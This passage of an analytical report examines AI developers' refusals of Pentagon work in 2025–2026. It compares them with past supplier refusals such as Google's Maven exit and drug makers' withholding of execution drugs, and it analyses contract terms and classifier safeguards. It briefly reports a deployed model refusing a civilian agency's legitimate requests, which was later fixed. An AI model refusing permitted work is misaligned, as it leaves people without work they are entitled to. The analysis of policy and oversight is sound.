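Finally, governments learn from refusals. If the Pentagon's switch to several suppliers cuts the delay from seven months to one, the next developer to refuse on its own avoids about 4.4 months of use instead of 9.8. Refusing would then backfire once a substitute supported only about 8% more of the disputed use, instead of 31% more.

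## What other suppliers' refusals changed

The calculation had to assume how long a substitute takes to arrive and how good it is. Other suppliers' past refusals to governments give some idea of realistic values. The refusals below come from software, cloud computing, electronics and medicine. Dow Chemical, which kept selling napalm under heavy protest until a competitor took the contract, is included for comparison. These cases are all famous, so they are not a fair sample. Hardly anyone writes about it when a company quietly declines to bid and another wins, so the famous cases probably make refusals look more effective than they usually are.

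### Google leaves Project Maven

Google's contract for Project Maven became public in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a protest letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018), and about a dozen resigned. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter (The Intercept, 2018). On 1 June, Google told its staff that it would finish the contract, which ran into 2019, and would not seek another (The Next Web, *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends*, 2018).

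A week later Pichai published AI principles that barred Google from building weapons, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. Google would keep working with the military in areas like cybersecurity and training. In October it dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

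The Pentagon does not seem to have had much trouble replacing Google. The Intercept (2019) reports that other technology giants had wanted the work before Google won it, and AI News (2019) reports that Palantir had taken it up by December 2019. Google had given the Pentagon months of notice. It had also built its tools on TensorFlow, machine-learning software that anyone could already use.

There is no public evidence that the change slowed Maven. Google was among the world's leaders in image recognition in 2018, so the military may have had a worse tool for a while, but nobody outside the program has compared Palantir's work with what Google would have built. In the long run, Google's departure made room for Palantir, which had none of Google's doubts and which the Pentagon would now struggle to replace.

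No large rival joined Google in refusing. In October 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that his company would keep selling technology to the military, and Amazon's Jeff Bezos said the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon. Smaller firms were willing too. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms and found that the industry sees the Pentagon as an attractive customer. Bowne thought that contract law and procurement rules were among the biggest obstacles to working with these firms. If so, the Pentagon could have found even more substitutes by simplifying its contracting process.

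Congress passed no law in response to the protest at Google. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for its own use of AI in February 2020, probably in part because of the protest, but it can change them whenever it likes.

Google then gradually reversed its refusal. In December 2022 it won a share of the cloud contract that replaced the one it had withdrawn from. In February 2025 it deleted its promise not to build weapons or surveillance tools. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, justified the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. After Google signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon in 2026, Nolan (2026) judged in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that employees now seemed to have limited leverage.

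### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The unit recorded millions of calls a day and kept up to 8,000 terabytes of the recordings in a Dutch data center, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a later Guardian story reprinted in the Irish Examiner. Intelligence sources said officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza.

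Microsoft's terms of service forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September, Brad Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli military. The refusal was narrow, since the "vast majority" of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military was unaffected, according to a spokesperson quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025). The company still sells the defense ministry software, cloud services and AI for translation.

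Unit 8200 seems to have lost very little use of its archive. The Guardian's sources said the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* also mentions public reports of a planned transfer to a competitor. If those reports are right, the unit was already leaving about seven weeks before Microsoft cut it off, and the delay (*d* in the calculation) was close to zero.

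Microsoft acted late because it did not know what its customer was doing. It doesn't look at customers' content, even during an investigation, so its reviewers worked from invoices, emails and other business records. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Smith later thanked the Guardian for information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself. Without a leak, a supplier that doesn't look at its customers' content may never learn of a use it would refuse to support.

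The affair had larger effects over the following months. Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's work, and the subsidiary's head left in May 2026. By then, according to estimates reported by The Jerusalem Post, Israeli defense units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, and both sides expected to renew Microsoft's contract at a smaller scale. The ministry must have spent money and effort moving those systems. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* presents the cutoff as one drawback of Israel's reliance on foreign clouds.

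Neither Amazon nor Google followed Microsoft's example, and they may not have been free to. They won Israel's main government cloud tender, Nimbus, in 2021. In October 2025 the Guardian reported that the Nimbus contract forbids both companies from suspending Israel's service, even if Israel breaks their terms of use. If Unit 8200's recordings did go to Amazon under that contract, they moved from a supplier that had enforced its rule against mass surveillance, though belatedly, to one that had given up its power to enforce such a rule.

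The refusal changed no law. Microsoft has not announced that it has restored the services. It is tightening its reviews of national security contracts before signing them and has opened a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) reports that nobody at Microsoft or its law firm established what was in the data.

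### Dow Chemical and napalm

The napalm that American aircraft dropped on Vietnam was about half polystyrene, mixed with benzene and gasoline. These materials were common, and mixing them took no rare skill. Dow began supplying napalm in 1965, and students across the country were soon protesting against the company. In October 1967 police at the University of Wisconsin clubbed students who were blocking Dow's recruiters, and dozens of people went to the hospital. Napalm brought in less than 1% of Dow's revenue, but the company's executives kept selling it, arguing that a company should supply what its government needs in wartime.

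In 1969 a much smaller company, American Electric, underbid Dow and took over its napalm contract. Dow may have been glad to lose it. The change made no visible difference to the war, and American and South Vietnamese aircraft went on dropping napalm. This is good evidence that a refusal by Dow in 1969 would have achieved almost nothing directly. It is weaker evidence about 1965, when demand was growing fast and a refusal might have delayed the military by a few months.

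In 1968 the Medical Committee for Human Rights, a group of doctors that owned a few Dow shares, proposed a partial refusal, under which the company would sell napalm only to buyers who gave reasonable assurance that they would not use it on people. Dow would not put the proposal to a shareholder vote, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates such votes, sided with the company. In 1970 a federal appeals court told the commission to reconsider, in a ruling that helped shareholders raise ethical questions at other companies. Dow held the vote in 1971, after it had lost the contract, and fewer than 3% of the voters supported the proposal.

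States agreed in 1980 to restrict the use of incendiary weapons near civilians, and the United States joined that agreement in 2009, with a reservation. There is no sign that any supplier's decision did much to bring this about.

### Parts for landmines

In 1996 and 1997 Human Rights Watch asked 47 American companies that had helped make antipersonnel mines to promise never to do so again. Its report *Exposing the Source* (1997) records that 17 agreed, 17 declined and 13 did not reply in writing. The number agreeing soon rose to 19, according to Multinational Monitor (1998), and Quantic Industries changed its mind in 2000 and became the twentieth.

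In July 1996, Motorola became the first supplier to promise to do everything reasonable to avoid knowingly selling parts for antipersonnel mines. It had investigated after a film shot in Cambodia in 1995 showed a Khmer Rouge guerrilla opening a Chinese mine with a Motorola chip inside. Motorola also sent its subsidiaries a forty-page manual on how to carry out the policy. Many of the companies that followed used the same wording, and the president of AVX, an electronics firm, wrote that the firm would "definitely take the same position Motorola has".

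This is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that one refusal makes others more likely, which produced most of the effect in the earlier calculation with several suppliers. But the promise cost companies little, because Human Rights Watch found that mines did not seem to be a significant source of income for any American company. Most of the companies with the most to lose declined to make it. Alliant Techsystems, which had won $336 million in contracts for antipersonnel and antitank mines between 1985 and 1995, declined, as did General Electric, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon.

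The Pentagon lost nothing at the time, because it had stopped buying mines. Its last orders, to replace mines used in the 1991 Gulf War, were complete by the end of 1996. In a letter of October 1994, almost two years before Motorola's announcement, the Pentagon said it had no plans to buy any more through fiscal year 2004. These dates rule out the companies' promises as the reason production ended.

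If the Pentagon had wanted more mines, the refusals might have mattered in a way that one AI developer's refusal does not. A mine needs all of its parts, so a company can stop production by refusing if nobody else makes its part. But mines mostly used ordinary capacitors, diodes and resistors, which many firms sell. Vishay, a components maker that declined to promise anything, said it often did not know who its final customers were, and even Motorola promised only that it would not knowingly sell parts for mines.

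American policy on mines has since changed with the president. The Obama administration banned production in 2014. Senator Patrick Leahy said the ban made official "what has been informal fact for a decade and a half", as Just Security reported. The first Trump administration undid that policy in January 2020, and the Biden administration restored the ban in June 2022, according to Landmine Monitor's *United States Mine Ban Policy*. In a memo of 2 December 2025, the Department of War (2025) again allowed the armed forces to produce and acquire landmines, as long as they destroy or deactivate themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) lists five countries that seem to be producing or developing antipersonnel mines now, and the United States is not among them.

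A new order from the Pentagon would therefore be the first real test of the promises, and some of the companies that made them now have new owners. Raytheon bought Hughes Aircraft at the end of 1997, and Vishay took control of Siliconix in 1998. Both buyers had declined to renounce mines themselves.

### Drugs for lethal injection

Until 2010, most American executions began with an injection of sodium thiopental, an anesthetic. Hospira was the only American company that made it. After production problems, Hospira planned to make the drug in Italy, but the Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that it would not be used in executions. Hospira could not guarantee this, and in January 2011 it dropped the drug, so hospitals lost it too.

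Many states switched to another anesthetic, pentobarbital. Its Danish manufacturer, Lundbeck, responded in July 2011 by selling it only through a distributor that turned prisons away. Other companies set up similar controls. When Pfizer did so in May 2016, states lost their last open-market source of federally approved drugs to use in executions. By then, more than 20 companies had refused to supply drugs for that purpose.

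Governments outside the United States helped the suppliers that refused. Britain restricted exports of the anesthetic thiopental in late 2010, and a year later the European Union began to require a license to export such drugs if they might be used in executions. American federal courts then blocked states from importing thiopental that the Food and Drug Administration had not approved.

States found several ways around the refusals. They bought pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, and passed laws to keep the sellers' names secret. They also tried other drugs, such as the sedative midazolam. Alabama began executing prisoners with nitrogen gas in 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad three times in 2025.

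The refusals delayed some states much longer than others. Oklahoma had started using pentobarbital in December 2010, before Hospira quit. Texas has executed people regularly with pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies since 2013. South Carolina executed nobody between May 2011 and September 2024, largely because it could not get the drugs, and it resumed only after its legislature passed a secrecy law. Ohio has not executed anyone since July 2018. Its governor, Mike DeWine, said that companies whose drugs the state used for executions might stop selling it medicines for patients.

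A similar fear stopped Missouri from using propofol in an execution in 2013. Doctors and a German manufacturer had warned that Europe might restrict exports of the drug, one of the most common anesthetics in American hospitals. Missouri's hospitals could not easily do without it, so the governor called off the execution and the state found another drug for executions.

The drugs that states could still get were often expensive or worse than the ones they replaced. In 2025 Indiana's governor said the state had paid around $300,000 for a dose of pentobarbital, and some doses had expired before anyone used them. In 2017 Arkansas scheduled eight executions in eleven days because its midazolam was about to expire, and carried out four. In 2014 Arizona took nearly two hours to kill Joseph Wood with midazolam and another drug. When the Supreme Court considered midazolam the next year, Justice Samuel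 Alito asked whether courts should tolerate a "guerrilla war" against the death penalty that deprives states of better drugs. The companies' refusals made some executions more painful, though opponents of executions can reply that states chose to go ahead with drugs they knew little about.

Executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016 and 11 in 2021, then rose to 25 in 2024 and 47 in 2025, according to the Death Penalty Information Center, an American research group. The drug companies were not responsible for the whole decline. Executions had been falling since 1999, when there were 98, because juries were imposing fewer death sentences, and the pandemic kept the 2021 figure low. States still used lethal injection for 39 of the 47 executions in 2025, so the companies had not made it impossible.

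The companies have kept their restrictions for over a decade, but they've had mixed success enforcing them once a state has the drugs. In July 2018, a Nevada judge halted an execution after a manufacturer, Alvogen, complained that the state had obtained its midazolam improperly. A month later, another manufacturer, Fresenius Kabi, made a similar complaint in Nebraska, but the courts rejected it and the state carried out the execution.

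### Why the drug companies had more effect

| Case | Arrival of a substitute | Cost to the buyer | Did others follow? | Change in law | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | By late 2019 | None known | No | None | Weapons pledge dropped in 2025 |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Apparently before the cutoff | Moving data and systems | No | None | So far |
| Dow, no refusal | At once, in 1969 | None known | Does not apply | Limits on use from 1980, for other reasons | Does not apply |
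| Landmine parts, from 1996 | Not needed | None | 20 of 47 firms agreed | Production ban made and undone twice | Untested |
| Execution drugs, from 2011 | From almost at once to 13 years | Delays, high prices, worse drugs | Yes, over 20 firms | Export and import controls, then state secrecy laws | Yes, but states buy elsewhere |

The drug companies did more than the others to obstruct a government that still wanted what they sold. They had few competitors, and a new one could not openly enter the market without federal approval. Napalm and landmine parts were far easier to copy, and Maven had rival bidders from the start. Frontier AI resembles the drugs in that few companies can make it, though in 2026 the Pentagon needed only about seven months to replace Claude.

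The drug companies' refusals also had laws behind them that the buyers could not change. South Carolina has no say in European export rules and cannot overrule the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A national government has more options. In 2019 the US Justice Department declared that the FDA had no authority over drugs meant for executions. The federal government, which had found its own supply of pentobarbital, then executed 13 people between July 2020 and January 2021, after 17 years without an execution. The Pentagon's position is more like the Justice Department's than South Carolina's, and American law currently helps the Pentagon punish a refusal.

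Companies copied each other's refusals when the business they gave up was small. Executions were a tiny, embarrassing market for drug companies that mainly sell to hospitals, and electronics companies lost little by giving up landmine business. Military cloud and AI contracts are much more valuable, and when companies gave those up, competitors took the business. The smaller cases still suggest a way to coordinate that would carry less antitrust risk than an agreement among competitors. Human Rights Watch approached the landmine companies one at a time and publicized their answers, and Reprieve, a British human rights group, did much the same with drug companies. Each company could then decide separately, knowing what the others had done.

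The comparison with drugs is weakest on whether a supplier can cut off access later. Prisons use up doses at each execution and stored doses expire, so a manufacturer can refuse each time the state wants more, but the developer of an open-weight model can't cut off access once the weights are released.

A proprietary model falls somewhere in between, depending on whose computers it runs on. If the supplier hosts it, the supplier can switch it off, as Microsoft did with its services for Unit 8200. Lawfare described this as a private "kill switch" over state surveillance. If a copy runs on the military's own systems, as Claude did, the developer can withhold only the next version. Unlike an expired drug, which may stop working, the old version will still work, though it will fall behind newer models.

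## What a supplier can secure by contract

Many people who accept the inevitability argument conclude that a developer should sell to the military and try to shape how it uses AI. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is the fullest statement of this view. The company published it on 28 February, the day after it reached its deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI wrote that the military needs strong models because potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems. OpenAI also wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and AI developers, so it asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic.

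OpenAI set three red lines for its models, which must not carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It believed its agreement protected these limits better than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, because the agreement combined contract terms with safeguards that OpenAI would run itself. By signing, the company also got a place in a working group where the Pentagon planned to discuss new AI capabilities and privacy with developers.

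Altman gave his employees a blunter reason in early March. According to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026), he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". In terms of the earlier calculation, he expected a substitute with a high *q*, and he thought the country would be better off if OpenAI did the work instead.

Critics thought OpenAI had given the Pentagon nearly everything it wanted. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the agreement "80% safety theater", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, read the published wording as requiring the Pentagon to obey the law and its own policies, which it can change whenever it wants.

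### How each kind of condition works

Suppliers often restrict what the government may do with their products. When an agency buys ordinary commercial software, it starts from the seller's standard terms and must negotiate for wider rights (Washington Technology, *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, 2026). The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with frontier developers were "other transactions", which fall outside the government's main purchasing rules, so the two sides could agree on almost any terms.

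The type of agreement also affects what happens after a breach. A supplier that thinks the government has broken the terms of an ordinary federal contract typically has to keep working and claim money later. Under an other transaction agreement, the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated.

The simplest condition is a contractual ban on particular uses, like Anthropic's. It can forbid a use that the law allows, but on a classified network the supplier may be unable to check whether the customer complies. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, scores prompts for risk, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't see the scores and that the scoring system can't block anything.

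Contrary to the court's account, the blogger thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude Gov's classifiers could refuse requests and Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. The court's account is more reliable, because it rests on evidence the government did not dispute. If the Pentagon broke the ban, Anthropic would therefore probably have to learn of it from a leak, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200. Anthropic might also have no direct claim against the government, because the military got Claude partly through Palantir, and the relevant limits may be in Palantir's contracts.

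OpenAI's agreement relies mainly on references to existing law. These can be useful even when they add no new rule, because OpenAI generally couldn't sue over a violation of someone else's constitutional rights but could claim that the Pentagon had broken its agreement. However, the government decides what the law means when it uses the model, and resolving a dispute would probably take months or years.

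OpenAI says its agreement also holds the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons rules in force when it signed, even if the government later loosens them. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that the published wording doesn't do this. The wording cites the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, but only to describe what the directive requires. It also has no "freezing clause", a provision that some international investors use to fix the applicable law at the date of signing.

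Some of the precedents that Howard and Versweyveld cite fit OpenAI's case poorly, because they concern contracts that a later law made illegal. OpenAI's problem would be a later rule that permits more, and such a rule would not by itself release the Pentagon from a promise to do less than the law allows. But Howard and Versweyveld are probably right that the published text contains no clear promise of that kind, though the full agreement might.

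A supplier can also run technical safeguards itself. OpenAI's safeguards, which it calls a "safety stack", include classifiers, programs that monitor how people use the model. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers and use them to verify that nobody crosses its red lines. Such a safeguard can stop a forbidden use when someone attempts it, without waiting for a court. OpenAI has not published what its staff can see on a classified network.

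The rest of the contract may undercut these safeguards. The published text doesn't settle which provision prevails if the Pentagon may use a model for all lawful purposes but a classifier blocks one of them. According to thezvi, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought so hard over the words "all lawful use" because both believed that a developer that accepted them could no longer legally design its safeguards to refuse lawful requests. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has since drafted a clause that would prohibit AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's discretionary policies.

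OpenAI also relies on supplying its models only through the cloud. It says fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which it does not provide. But a drone with a working data link could take instructions from a model in a distant data center. Anthropic reportedly thought the cloud condition made no difference, because any such use would run in the cloud anyway.

OpenAI also promised that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would work on the deployment. They might notice a misuse that nobody else outside the government would hear about, but they generally couldn't tell the public or uncleared colleagues about classified work. OpenAI has not said that they could stop an operation, and Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

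An audit would let the supplier, or an independent inspector with a security clearance, examine records of how the military had used a model. It would come too late to prevent misuse, but it would make a written ban much easier to enforce. None of the terms that developers have published or reporters have described include a right to an audit.

The supplier's last resort is to end the contract. By then the forbidden use has already happened, and in wartime the government may not let the supplier leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

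In *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, Wiblin (2026) claimed that the government had accepted from OpenAI the same termination conditions it supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic. He cited no source, and the public record doesn't support the claim. Neither company has published its termination clause. OpenAI has said only that it could end the agreement if the government broke the terms. It has not disclosed how much notice it must give or whether the Pentagon would get a chance to fix the breach.

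The Pentagon's recorded complaints were also mostly about other things, namely Anthropic's limits on use, its alleged wish to approve operations, and the danger of tampering. Wiblin could have made a better-supported point by saying that the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI on the same two subjects, surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### The terms compared

| Agreement | General permission | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Control of safeguards |
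|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Usage policy with restrictions | Bans mass surveillance | Bans lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic trains the model but can't alter a deployed copy |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | All lawful purposes | No "unconstrained monitoring", with reference to existing law | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human | OpenAI claims "full discretion" |
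| OpenAI, as amended in March | Same | Adds a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Same | Same |
| Google, April 2026 (as reported) | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Same wording, including target selection | Google must help adjust them on request |
| Eight companies, 1 May 2026 | "Lawful operational use" | No common terms published | No common terms published | No common terms published |

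Anthropic's 2025 contract is not public, but the court record shows that by January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Its two bans applied whether or not the law allowed the use. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted in *Anthropic and the Department of War* (thezvi, 2026), says the weapons ban covered systems that identify, track and kill people without human oversight.

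Anthropic uses a published "constitution" to shape Claude's values. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) points out that this document tells the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. But Anthropic said that its military models would not necessarily be trained on it, so outsiders can't infer from it what Claude would have refused to do for the Pentagon.

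During the failed negotiations of February 2026, the Pentagon offered to promise human oversight and an ability to override or disable the AI, but only "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought those words would let the Pentagon avoid keeping the promise by deciding that oversight was not appropriate. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the latest draft contained "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

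The two sides may have been close to agreement on weapons. According to an account quoted in thezvi's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, the talks collapsed over the analysis of bulk data about Americans, such as their search histories, movements and credit card purchases.

A US under secretary of state defended treating OpenAI and Anthropic differently, in a post copied by the forum user quantumwannabe. The official wrote that limits defined by reference to law were acceptable, but that Anthropic's were "purely subjective", and that Anthropic had rejected the same compromise OpenAI accepted. OpenAI's February wording does define its limits by reference to law. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only in cases "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon writes Department policy.

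The March amendment goes further on surveillance. It states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and it specifically mentions commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a new agreement.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought the amendment could go beyond existing law if the Pentagon applied it in good faith, because existing law lets intelligence agencies analyze purchased data about Americans. But he said a hostile government lawyer might get around it by arguing that "surveillance" has a narrow technical meaning in intelligence law, which covers intercepting communications but not searching purchased records. "Tracking" and "monitoring" might cover only searches that continue over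 time, so a single query for everyone who visited a certain mosque and booked a flight would be allowed. Tillipman had a similar worry about the word "intentionally", which might exclude information on Americans that the model produced while doing another task.

Google's April agreement extended an existing contract to classified networks. According to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, it states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the oversight condition may apply to both uses. If it does, the sentence doesn't rule out mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight. The agreement also mentions target selection, which is broader than anything in OpenAI's published weapons clause, but it gives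 Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google defended the agreement as part of its support for national security and said it was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of companies doing such work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Google could also point out that its main rivals had agreed to similar terms and that refusing had become risky for a business.

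Less is known about the agreements of 1 May. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the phrase "lawful operational use" comes from the Pentagon's announcement, so it may not appear in any contract. The Decoder only presumes that the other companies accepted OpenAI's terms, and Google's reported terms show that this can't be entirely right.

### What Anthropic's stand changed in the terms

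OpenAI's March amendment is the most likely case of a contract term becoming stricter because of Anthropic. It mentions purchased data, which OpenAI's original wording did not. Anthropic's talks reportedly collapsed over that subject, and Amodei had raised it in public a few days before the amendment. OpenAI added it within three days, after protests from users and employees.

OpenAI says the Pentagon had always shared its commitment against domestic surveillance and that the two sides only made this explicit. That may be what they intended, but it doesn't explain why they left it out of the first version. Without Anthropic's refusal, few people outside the government would have paid attention to the clause, so the refusal probably caused the change, at least indirectly. OpenAI still had to be a supplier to obtain the change. The episode therefore supports the view that a supplier can influence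 terms from inside, but it also suggests that OpenAI's influence depended on another company's refusal.

The amendment was a limited improvement. It left the weapons clause unchanged, and the Pentagon did not make OpenAI's terms a minimum for all suppliers. Eight weeks later, Google accepted a weaker sentence on surveillance and agreed to help change its safety settings on request. Google may have asked for less than OpenAI, or the Pentagon may have been less willing to compromise once it had other suppliers.

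### The Pentagon's reliability objection

Commanders need to know that a tool will work before they plan an operation around it, and the Pentagon objects that suppliers' limits make this uncertain. A model might refuse a request during a battle, and people could die while someone looks for another way to do the job. Its supplier might decide that a mission violates the contract and threaten to withdraw, or might change how the next version behaves. In a March 2026 memo, Michael warned that the military would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

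AFPI told the D.C. Circuit that a vendor's ability to withhold critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it can endanger operations even if the vendor never intends sabotage. The court agreed that the Pentagon reasonably feared a refusal during active operations, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Even a limit that everyone supports can be hard to apply. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, cited a term forbidding the military to target innocent civilians. Someone has to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting, and Luckey thinks elected leaders should make those decisions, not a supplier's executives. Michael described a related problem for contractors in November, when he told CNBC that companies that supply the Pentagon develop weapons, so a model they can't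 use for that work is a risk to the supply chain (Freedom Bunker has the interview).

The main reply is that a military can plan around a limit it knows about. Commanders already do this with aircraft that can't fly in bad weather. If Claude may not select and attack targets without human approval, a unit can put a person in charge of that step or use another system. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's two bans since it began using Claude.

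The technical evidence that persuaded Judge Lin also supports this reply. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The best-documented cases of Claude refusing requests occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency that was using the commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

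But a commander can plan around a limit only if it is clear. "Mass domestic surveillance" has no standard definition in American law, and nobody can predict exactly which requests a trained model will refuse. Exceptions can add to the uncertainty. If Michael is right that Anthropic offered to consider exceptions by phone in real time, the offer made the ban more flexible but made it harder for a commander to know in advance which uses of Claude would be allowed.

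The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic seems to have been more about who interprets the limits than about whether the model would work. OpenAI says it can update its classifiers while the military is using the model, whereas Anthropic could not interfere with a running copy of Claude, so the risk of interruption is greater under OpenAI's agreement. The Pentagon accepted that agreement anyway, probably because it leaves the government to decide what is lawful.

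### Which conditions bind

The conditions most likely to hold are those the Pentagon can't break without the supplier's help. OpenAI's refusal to supply models that run on weapons is one, and its refusal to serve the National Security Agency without a new agreement is probably another. A company can also decline a project. Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware, and that decision did not depend on how anyone interpreted a contract.

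Safeguards that a supplier runs itself can also bind the government, provided the government has no right to change them. Google reportedly gave the government a right to ask for changes. OpenAI says it gave no such right, but it hasn't published enough of its agreement for outsiders to check.

Anthropic's written bans were legally binding, but Anthropic could not tell whether the Pentagon obeyed them. OpenAI's amended surveillance clause is a real promise, though its scope is disputed. OpenAI's weapons clause and Google's "should not" wording mainly state the parties' intentions. Such statements still have some value because an official who wants to resist an improper order can cite them.

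If the alternative is a supplier as permissive as Altman expected xAI to be, a developer that stays might need to prevent far less of a disputed use than the 27% in the earlier example, and preventing any of it might be enough. Outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI meets either standard, because it has not published how often its safeguards block anything on classified networks. Altman told employees he hoped that having the best models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". If that is why the Pentagon tolerates the safeguards, OpenAI will find them harder to keep whenever a more compliant rival has an equally good model.

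## What employees, customers and legislators have changed

In the earlier example with several suppliers, one refusal prevented very little unless it made other refusals more likely. A refusal can also influence people who don't run AI companies. Employees at other companies can demand the same limits, customers can leave a company that signs, and legislators can turn the limits into law. All three groups acted in the months after February 2026, but Anthropic's refusal was not the only cause. The war with Iran began the day after the break, and some technology workers were already protesting their employers' work for immigration agencies.

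### Employees at Google and OpenAI

Shortly before Hegseth's deadline, Google and OpenAI employees published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". More than 200 people had signed by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that the total soon passed 450, almost 400 of them from Google. By 4 March, 957 had signed, according to the South Korean newspaper story *“우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발* (김, 2026).

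The signers urged their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. This was a partial refusal, on the same two subjects as Anthropic's. The signers thought the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, and that this could work only while none of them knew the others' positions.

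More than 100 Google AI employees made a similar demand in a separate letter to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had already voiced support for Anthropic's position (The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*). In another letter, worker groups told the leaders of Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's advances and to be open about their contracts with immigration agencies (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*).

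Managers at OpenAI and Google expressed sympathy, then signed deals with the Pentagon. Altman told his staff that OpenAI was working on a Pentagon contract with the same safety guidelines Anthropic wanted. *Anthropic Blacklisted, OpenAI Welcomed* (Harvey, 2026) reports that about 60 OpenAI employees had signed the open letter by the time he announced the deal. That is a small share of the company, so the letter probably wasn't the main reason Altman promised those limits.

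In April, more than 560 Google employees, including more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers, asked Sundar Pichai to turn down all classified military work (ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*). They asked for more than the February signers had because they feared the military could use Gemini on classified networks for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance without employees finding out. Google signed a deal for classified work anyway. Far more employees had protested in 2018, when Google gave up Project Maven.

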